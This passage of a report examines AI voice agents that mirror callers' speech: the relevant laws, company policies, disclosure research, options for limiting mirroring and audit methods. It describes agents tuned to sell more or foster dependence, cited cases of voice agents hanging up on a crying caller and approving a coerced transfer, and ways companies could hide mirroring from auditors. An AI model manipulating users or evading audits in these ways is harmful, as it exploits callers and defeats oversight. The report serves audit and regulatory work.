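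A company doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The European Commission wants companies to use this exception only when there is almost no doubt, and lists speech patterns, vocal tone and personalisation among the things to consider. An agent that mirrors its callers may seem more human than one with a flat, unchanging voice, so its maker would find it harder to rely on the exception. This is about the only point at which mirroring matters in the rules on AI notices, which don't require a company to tell callers that the agent adapts its voice.

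A company that uses emotion recognition on people has a separate duty to tell them. The airline therefore has to tell callers even if it bought the agent from someone else. It does not have to explain why it wants to know how they feel.

### Voice recordings as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a mirroring agent whether or not it infers emotions. A recording of an identifiable caller is personal data, and so is her usual speaking pace if the airline stores it with her booking. The airline needs a legal basis for using such data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. It must also tell her why it is using the data, which the AI Act's notices leave out. Of the European rules, this requirement comes closest to giving callers the information they would most want. An airline that said it measured pace "to make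 calls clearer" would have trouble justifying the use of the same data to find out who buys insurance under pressure.

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. The European Commission notes that the GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, because the data must make it possible to identify a particular person. A voiceprint does this, but an average pace of 4.6 syllables per second doesn't, since many people talk at that speed. Illinois's strict Biometric Information Privacy Act similarly covers voiceprints but probably not averages of pace or loudness.

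Callers in Europe can also ask for a copy of their data and make a company stop using it for direct marketing. These rights are most useful against an agent that builds a profile of someone's speech over many calls. If an agent measures a caller's pace, adjusts to it and discards the measurement a second later, the caller has little data to request.

### American rules on unfairness, calls and companions

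The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Speaking faster makes no factual claim, so mirroring a caller's pace would be hard to challenge as deceptive. It would be easier to challenge an agent that copied callers' accents to pass as local.

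In the United States, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has held since 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The $1.9 million that callers lost in $19 purchases might count as substantial, although it probably wouldn't meet the AI Act's harm test. Callers also can't easily avoid an influence they don't notice. The FTC would still need evidence that mirroring caused those sales, and the best source would be the airline's own trial.

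The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Companies therefore generally need consent before an AI agent calls someone's mobile phone, and the agent has to identify the business responsible. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. The rules are the same whether or not the agent mirrors the person's speech, and they don't apply when the customer calls the company.

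States have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a spoken or written notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break for users known to be minors. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

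California's definition of a companion chatbot mentions adaptive, humanlike responses and the ability to sustain a relationship, so a voice that mirrors its user might help bring a product under the law. The law would still allow the mirroring as long as the company gives the required notices. It also excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Washington State's House Bill 2225, as drafted in January 2026, went further for minors by targeting manipulative engagement techniques, such as excessive praise intended to foster attachment. Mirroring that a company had tuned to keep teenagers talking would arguably be another such technique.

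### China's rules on humanlike services

Five Chinese agencies issued measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, partly out of concern about emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Content for minors must not trigger extreme emotional responses or encourage harmful habits.

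How someone speaks is part of their communication style, so this definition comes closer to covering prosody than those in the American laws. A companion that mirrored its users' voices would very likely fall under it. An airline's agent probably would not, because a call about a missed flight may be emotional but does not form a continuing emotional relationship. The December 2025 draft was less clear about its scope, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked at the time whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

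The draft also barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Because such a rule concerns the company's goal, it covers mirroring without mentioning it. A company that adjusted its companion's voice to keep lonely users talking longer would break the rule, whether it used pace, pitch or flattery. Article 10 of the final measures also regulates design, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

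The Chinese draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence so they could step in when someone was in danger. The EU discourages companies from reading emotions in people's voices, so a company that sells the same voice companion in China and the EU may have to build two versions.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its guidance on voice includes being concise and conversational and using accents respectfully, but sets no limit on how closely a model may match the user's pace, pitch or loudness. Under its more general guidance, models should not manipulate users psychologically, and since October 2025 the document has also discouraged isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. A companion that used mirroring to make people dependent would go against this guidance, but the document gives no way to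 tell how much mirroring is too much.

Other developers' rules mostly concern imitating a particular person. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, prohibits cloning someone's voice without permission, and Google prohibits using its models to impersonate people deceptively. Google DeepMind's safety framework also treats harmful manipulation as a risk to test for, but it covers models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. An agent that keeps its own voice and speeds up when a caller does breaks none of these rules.

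Companies can also rewrite such documents at any time. The promises in them may still have some legal force in the United States, because the FTC has often treated a broken public promise as deception. A specific promise, such as "our agent never changes its voice to increase sales", would therefore bind a company more tightly than a general commitment to users' wellbeing, which may be why companies rarely make specific promises.

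### Whether telling people works

Most of these rules rely on disclosure, but experiments on AI labels suggest that disclosure changes less than lawmakers hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

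In *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them another loan. When the AI voice agent didn't disclose that it was an AI, it sold as well as the company's skilled staff and four times as well as its inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

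The two results are compatible. The customers could hang up, and calls were much shorter when the agent said it was an AI. People in the survey had agreed to read a message and could not leave as easily. A label may therefore make people leave without making those who stay harder to persuade. In the money game with cloned voices, where players also had little reason to leave, telling them that their partner was an AI had no significant effect overall.

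The drop in sales would probably be smaller today. Customers who had more experience with AI reacted less strongly in 2019, and many more people have that experience now. Someone who can rebook a flight only through an AI agent also has to stay on the line to do it.

None of these labels told people that the agent was adapting its voice to theirs. In virtual reality, people who noticed that a character was copying their head movements judged it less favourably, which suggests that telling people about mirroring could undo its benefit. But hearing a routine notice at the start of a call is different from noticing the mirroring oneself, and a caller may forget the notice by the time the agent offers her insurance.

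### Four ways to limit mirroring

Lawmakers or companies could go beyond the existing rules in at least four ways:

| Option | Main cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the agent adapts its voice | A few seconds per call | Probably small, unless it gives the reason |
| A setting that turns mirroring off | Low with a written rule, higher with a speech-to-speech model | Large for people who use it, who may be few |
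| A cap on how far the voice may adapt | Testing, and less help for callers who need big changes | Prevents extreme mirroring but perhaps not subtle influence |
| A ban in certain settings | Losing some useful adaptation, and disputes about what counts | Ends mirroring there, but leaves other persuasive voices |

A notice such as "This AI adjusts its pace and pitch to match yours" takes about four seconds at an ordinary pace, which is little for one call but adds up to some 11,000 hours over ten million. It also leaves out the purpose of the mirroring, which would put a caller on her guard. Few companies would volunteer that they mirror callers to increase sales, so the law would have to require them to disclose it, and regulators would need access to a company's internal trials to know when that was the purpose.

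A setting that turns mirroring off is more useful to callers because they can act on it. If the agent follows a written mirroring rule, the developer can build this by setting the gain to 0, but a speech-to-speech model told to keep a steady pace may not do so reliably. The bigger problem is that most people leave settings alone, so if mirroring is on by default, most callers will still hear it. Leaving it off until callers ask would protect more people, but those who need slower speech and don't ask for it would lose out. A sensible compromise is to let the agent slow down unasked when a caller seems not to follow, and to mirror in other ways only on request.

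A legal cap on mirroring needs to limit both the gain and the total change. If the law set only a maximum gain of 0.5, an agent that normally speaks at 5.0 syllables per second could go up to 6.25 when a caller speeds up by 50 percent, which is too fast for a booking reference. A limit on total change, say 10 percent, would prevent this. It would have to be measured from the agent's normal voice, because an agent that may change by 5 percent from one turn to the next could be 28 percent faster after five turns.

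Choosing a numerical cap on mirroring is difficult. In Buenos Aires, the apparent effect of loudness came from changes of less than a decibel. If that effect is real, any cap strict enough to prevent it would amount to a ban. Otherwise, a cap would mainly stop agents from sounding odd, which companies already have good reason to avoid. So far there is no evidence of a threshold separating harmless from harmful mirroring. Whoever sets a cap will also need a way to check compliance from recordings.

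A ban on mirroring makes most sense where people have a lot to lose. Someone behind on a debt may agree to payments they can't afford, and a collector doesn't need mirroring to state what is owed. American law already prohibits collectors from using unfair or misleading methods, so a ban would add a clear rule to that general one. With children, the case is strongest for companions, because children form attachments easily. It is weaker for tutors, since pupils who taught a mirroring robot learned no less on average than those who taught one that made the same small talk without mirroring. A school might reasonably want to test whether mirroring helps.

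Sales are harder to separate from service. The airline's call starts as a request for help and becomes a sales call when the agent mentions insurance. The agent could then stop adjusting its pace to match the caller's, but any trust it had gained by mirroring would remain. A ban on mirroring in sales could also push companies towards other persuasive voices. An authoritative voice that never adapts may influence purchases more than one that mirrors the caller.

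A narrower ban would avoid much of this. Companies could mirror callers, but could not choose or adjust an agent's voice based on how much people buy, how much they repay or how long they stay. The ban would allow the agent that slows down for an older caller, but not the airline's search for the pace that sells the most insurance. It would also cover voices that persuade without mirroring. However, regulators can't determine a company's purpose from a recording of a call, so they would also need its experiments, training goals and sales data.

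## How mirroring could be measured and audited

A limit on mirroring is enforceable only if someone can measure the mirroring. An outsider can do much of the measuring by calling the agent and playing prepared recordings. A full audit would start with a gain test, to see whether the agent's voice follows the caller's, and then run a reliance experiment, to see whether the mirroring changes what callers do. Nobody appears to have published either for a commercial voice agent, though most of the necessary tools exist.

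### Estimating the gain from test calls

An auditor can record someone asking an airline for a later flight, then use software to make versions that differ only in pace, only in pitch or only in loudness. They play each version to the agent many times and measure the pace, pitch and loudness of its replies. The recording can't adapt to the agent, so if the two voices grow more alike, the agent must have changed how it speaks.

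If the auditor plots the agent's relative change against the caller's, the slope of the best-fitting line is an estimate of the gain. The figures in this example are invented, and each row is an average of 20 calls:

| Caller's pace (syllables per second) | Caller's change | Agent's pace | Agent's change | Change when a fixed voice reads the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −20% | 4.68 | −6.4% | −1.8% |
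| 3.6 | −10% | 4.87 | −2.6% | −0.8% |
| 4.0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.4 | +10% | 5.16 | +3.2% | +0.6% |
| 4.8 | +20% | 5.29 | +5.8% | +2.0% |

The changes in each column average zero, so the slope is the sum of the caller's changes times the agent's, divided by the sum of the caller's changes squared:

(128 + 26 + 0 + 32 + 116) / (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400) = 302 / 1,000 ≈ 0.30

The agent seems to copy about 30 percent of each change in the caller's pace. But it may also have chosen different words for hurried callers, and some words are quicker to say than others. A booking reference takes longer per syllable than "no problem at all". To separate the two effects, the auditor transcribes the replies and has a static synthetic voice read them out. The static voice's pace, shown in the last column, still rises with the caller's, with a slope of 0.09. Wording therefore accounts for almost a third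 of the apparent mirroring, and the gain is closer to 0.21.

It's better to prevent the wording from changing. *StyleBench* (2026), which tests whether speech models can change their style on request, uses identical answers throughout its dialogues on speed, volume and pitch. An auditor could similarly ask the agent to read out the baggage rules word for word. But an agent may mirror less when it recites than when it converses, so the audit should include both.

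Replies to the same recording also vary in pace. Suppose their standard deviation is 5 percent. With one call at each of the five paces, the standard error of the slope is 5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16, so a true gain of 0.21 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 20 calls at each pace, the standard error falls to 5 / √20,000 ≈ 0.035, which gives a 95 percent range around 0.21 of about 0.14 to 0.28.

Speaking rate estimates from short replies are especially unreliable. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these estimates take about 12 seconds of speech to settle. Hallur and colleagues also measure pace with and without pauses. An auditor should do the same, because an agent can speed up by shortening the gaps between words without saying the words any faster.

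### What can distort the estimate

An agent may mishear fast callers more often and then have to clarify. The audiobook model that Qian and colleagues trained slowed down by about 5 percent in such cases. With a gain of 0.21, an agent speeds up by only about 4 percent when a caller speeds up by 20 percent, so a 5 percent slowdown would hide the mirroring completely. The auditor should analyse calls with misunderstandings separately.

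Interruptions can make an agent appear to mirror a speaker's pace when it is only reacting to being interrupted. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025), which tests how speech models handle people talking over them, found that GPT-4o spoke faster and at a higher pitch after an interruption. If the fast recordings in an audit interrupt the agent more often than the slow ones, this reaction will look like mirroring. Leaving a clear gap before each recording avoids the problem.

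**Delayed adaptation** is easy to miss in a test with one question and one answer. An agent that closes 30 percent of the remaining gap after each exchange makes only 30 percent of its eventual change by its first reply, but 83 percent by its fifth. An auditor could play ten turns at 4.0 syllables per second, then ten at 4.8, and track the agent's pace throughout. The agent's response to the new pace could also fade, as it would have in Buenos Aires once a player's new pace became the baseline for the next game. *Style Amnesia* (2025) describes speech models that speak fast in the first turn, as instructed, but not in later ones. An agent told by the airline to match its callers might similarly stop doing so halfway through a call.

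Hurried people often get louder as well as faster, so an auditor can't tell from a natural recording of a hurried caller which change the agent responded to. To separate the effects, the auditor can test every combination of three levels each of pace, pitch and loudness. That makes 27 combinations, or 540 calls at 20 calls per combination. The auditor can then regress each of the agent's three features on all three of the caller's, which gives nine slopes. The slope of the agent's pace on the caller's loudness, for instance, would show whether the agent slows down when callers shout.

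The auditor shouldn't average these slopes into one score, because an agent with a gain of 0.3 on pace and −0.3 on pitch would seem not to adapt. The auditor should also check any gain of zero on loudness, because many phones and calling apps even out the volume, so the agent may never have received the difference.

### Different gains for different callers

An agent might mirror young callers closely and older ones hardly at all, or follow some accents better than others. The auditor therefore has to estimate the gain (how much the agent's pace changes with the caller's) for each group and distinguish it from the agent's usual pace with that group. An agent that speaks slowly to everyone with a foreign accent, however fast they talk, isn't mirroring them, though they may well find it patronising. On a plot of the agent's pace against the caller's, this would change the height of the line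 but not its slope.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) provide the closest existing model for such an audit in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They used synthetic speech to create 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent, and had every voice say the same 120 sentences in the same styles. They then ran 11,520 trials each on OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, without inside access. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the difference between replies to two renderings of the same voice saying the same thing.

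When only the voice changed, OpenAI's replies changed 23 percent as much as when the words changed, and Google's 19 percent as much. Both models therefore respond to who seems to be speaking. But the measure combines the wording of the reply with its pitch, energy and pace, so it can't show whether the agent's voice moved towards the caller's, away from it, or not at all. To measure gain from similar recordings, researchers would need to analyse each feature separately and vary the caller's pace in known steps.

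In the study, OpenAI's model answered 93.8 percent of questions correctly for voices with a General American accent and 88.1 percent for those with a Mandarin accent. If an agent slows down whenever it has to clarify, misunderstandings alone could make its gain appear to differ by accent.

Each group needs several voices, or the auditor may mistake one speaker's quirks for the effect of an accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi used six per accent. To test whether a gap between groups was real, they repeatedly shuffled whole voices between the groups and counted how often chance produced a gap as large. Software that converts one voice into another is a poor way to make these recordings because, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), conventional voice conversion keeps the original speaker's accent.

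A voice agent might also treat synthetic callers differently from real ones. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) compared synthetic and human speech in a test of models that evaluate spoken replies, and found a rank correlation above 0.9 between the two sets of results for every model. That is encouraging, but these models were judging replies rather than producing them, so a gain test should include at least some human recordings.

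### Tools that already exist

An auditor who has only recordings of real calls can use the measures that speech scientists developed for human conversation. *Entrainment metrics*, a free Python library by Ernst, Galvez and Gravano, calculates proximity, convergence and synchrony for pitch, loudness and pace. *Interpersonal coordination in communication* allows for delay by using overlapping windows like Pérez's, but 25 seconds long instead of 16.

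The choice of measure can determine the result. In one conversation that Kruyt and colleagues analysed, the two speakers' pitch visibly rose and fell together, but only four of the 12 methods found entrainment, and two found disentrainment. Two of those four produced a single result for the whole collection of recordings, so they are weak evidence about that conversation. In a follow-up with three of the methods, changing how they adjusted for differences between speakers altered 12 of 60 results. There is no agreed standard measure, and Weise and Levitan found no general tendency underlying the various measures that could serve as one. A company that wanted to deny mirroring could try all 12 methods and publish the most convenient result. The auditor should name the measure before seeing any data and, where possible, use test calls rather than recordings of real calls.

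Hallur and colleagues instead check whether an agent's speech falls within the normal human range. They worked out typical values for pitch, pace and pauses from more than 4,000 hours of English conversation, and they flag an agent's speech if it is below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. This should flag about 10 percent of human speech. With one range for everyone, they flagged 21 percent of the calmest speakers for how much their pitch varied. Comparing calm speakers only with each other brought this down to 10 percent.

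This would catch an agent that mirrored a panicking caller to an absurd degree, but it would miss most ordinary mirroring. The middle half of the speakers ranged from 156 to 196 words per minute, so an agent could speed up by 26 percent, from one end of that range to the other, and still sound normal.

Benchmarks for speech models mostly test something different, whether a reply suits the way the user spoke. *TASTE2* (2026) distinguishes this ability from changing style on command, and tests only the latter. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) covers both in 1,001 spoken queries, but its tests of adapting to the situation mainly involve emotion, attitude, age and sounds such as laughter. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has users say the same sentence in two contrasting tones and scores the spoken replies. In its example, the user is angry about a new shopping mall and the model reply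 is empathetic. An agent that mirrored the anger and one that ignored it would presumably both score low, so the score can't be used as a measure of gain.

When Yang and colleagues used audio language models to score a reply, the models often reported a tone of voice that fitted the words but wasn't in the recording. An auditor is better off measuring pace, pitch and loudness directly from the sound.

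An audit of mirroring has to measure the agent's own voice, because asking the agent what it hears doesn't show whether it mirrors. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When asked directly, three of them could reliably tell that a caller sounded distressed. Yet in every run of a simulated emergency callback, all four hung up on a crying caller who insisted nothing was wrong. Similarly, an agent may be able to report that a caller is speaking fast without speaking any faster itself.

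The most useful work for testing limits on mirroring is on text. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) replayed the users' side of real conversations through different rules for matching their writing style. Full matching scored 1 for similarity to the user but only 0.542 for consistency from one turn to the next. A rule that smoothed the changes and capped each step scored 0.829 for similarity and 0.878 for consistency. It also cut the share of turns in which the chatbot switched between formal, neutral and informal language from 25 to 9 percent.

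Those scores come from a calculation that assumes the chatbot always hits its target style. When Brandt had two language models write the replies, the same rule still made them more consistent, but by much less (0.13 and 0.16). A company's stated cap may therefore differ from what users get, so the output is worth measuring. An auditor could use the same replay method for voice by playing one set of calls to an agent with its cap on and then off. This wouldn't show how either version affects trust, because measuring that requires live users.

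### Testing whether mirroring changes reliance

In the reliance experiment, the auditor randomly assigns people to the normal agent or to a version that doesn't mirror them. Both groups get some good advice and some bad, and the auditor counts how often people follow each. Volunteers playing for a small bonus would be better than real customers, because bad advice could cause a customer real harm, such as a missed flight.

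The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose half of the people using the static agent follow its advice, and the auditor wants to detect a change of 3 percentage points. With one choice per person, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice that splits evenly, and the 2 accounts for random error in both groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting a 6-point change takes about 1,090 people per group, while detecting a 1-point change takes about 39,000. The largest card-game study had 98 players in total.

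Asking each person several times helps, though less than one might expect, because some people accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. If each person gets ten pieces of good advice and ten of bad, and any two choices of the same kind by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed to detect a 3-point change in either kind is

4,360 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 ≈ 1,220 per group

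The auditor should report good and bad advice separately. In these invented results, mirroring raises acceptance of both by 6 points:

| | Static agent | Mirroring agent |
|---|---|---|
| People accept good advice | 70% | 76% |
| People accept bad advice | 40% | 46% |
| Right decisions if half the advice is bad | 65% | 65% |
| Right decisions if one piece in 20 is bad | 69.5% | 74.9% |

People have become more trusting of the agent but no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The extra trust helps them only if the agent is usually right. A single figure for how much people rely on the agent wouldn't show that they are no better at judging its advice.

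The hardest part for an outsider is getting a static agent to compare with. Without the company's help, an auditor could have one group of people record each turn, then use software to restore their usual pace, pitch and loudness before the agent receives it. The agent would then have almost nothing to mirror. A second group's recordings should go through the same software but come out unchanged, so that both groups have the same delays. However, in the first group the agent would also lose clues to how callers feel, and might choose different words as a result. A switch from the company that turns mirroring off would give a cleaner comparison, as long as the auditor runs the gain test on the static version to confirm that the switch works.

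Finding no difference wouldn't prove that mirroring is harmless. With 4,360 people per group and one choice each, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, and 2 points would be 200,000 decisions among ten million callers. Volunteers' voices may also vary as little as the card players' did, so the auditor could add time pressure to the task and measure how much the voices varied.

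### What only the company can supply

Neither stage can show why an agent mirrors. Yang and colleagues trained a speech model by rewarding replies whose content and style suited the user's voice. A company could train another model by rewarding longer conversations, and the two might sound much the same in a test call. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to see what each developer rewarded.

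System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its agent, matter just as much. In a simulated bank call, the four systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested approved a transfer from a frightened-sounding caller in 19 of 20 runs. After the researchers told them not to act on the words alone when a voice signalled distress or coercion, the systems escalated 15 of 20 such calls. A gain test on OpenAI's or Google's standard model is therefore weak evidence of how an airline's agent built on it behaves. The auditor has to test the airline's own agent and read its instructions, including any that software adds during a call. Brandt's chatbot, for instance, mirrored users by following new instructions on every turn, such as to adopt a casual, relaxed tone. Anyone with the logs could read these instructions in plain English.

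| What the auditor wants to know | What they need from the company |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent mirrors | Permission for several thousand test calls, and a version that stays the same during them |
| Whether mirroring changes reliance | A static setting, and a safe way to include wrong advice |
| Whether the company intended it | System prompts, voice settings, training objectives and a history of changes |
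| Whether it raises sales or lengthens calls | Results of every live experiment that varied the voice, including those the company abandoned |

Live experiments are the most valuable of these records. An airline that has tested two voices on a million customers already knows more about its agent's influence than an auditor could learn from 8,720 volunteers. The request should cover every experiment in which the agent's voice varied, whatever the company called it, because software that chooses a pace for each caller based on what sells could end up mirroring people even if no document uses the word "mirroring".

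An auditor can look for signs of this from outside by measuring the gain separately for each part of a call. If the airline's agent had a gain of 0.1 while rebooking a flight and 0.5 while offering insurance, the airline would need to explain the difference. The two parts involve different sentences, which might account for it, so the auditor should repeat the wording check for each part.

Companies will object that these records contain trade secrets and customers' voices. An auditor could work on the company's computers and take away only the slopes, the group averages and their margins of error. That protects callers, but the company would then control which data the auditor sees. As an independent check, the auditor could place test calls from ordinary phone numbers, so that the company can't tell them apart from customers' calls. If the gain in those calls differed from the gain in the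 company's records, the auditor should ask for more data. The auditor should also repeat the test calls after each major update, because a new model can change the gain even if the company's instructions to it stay the same.
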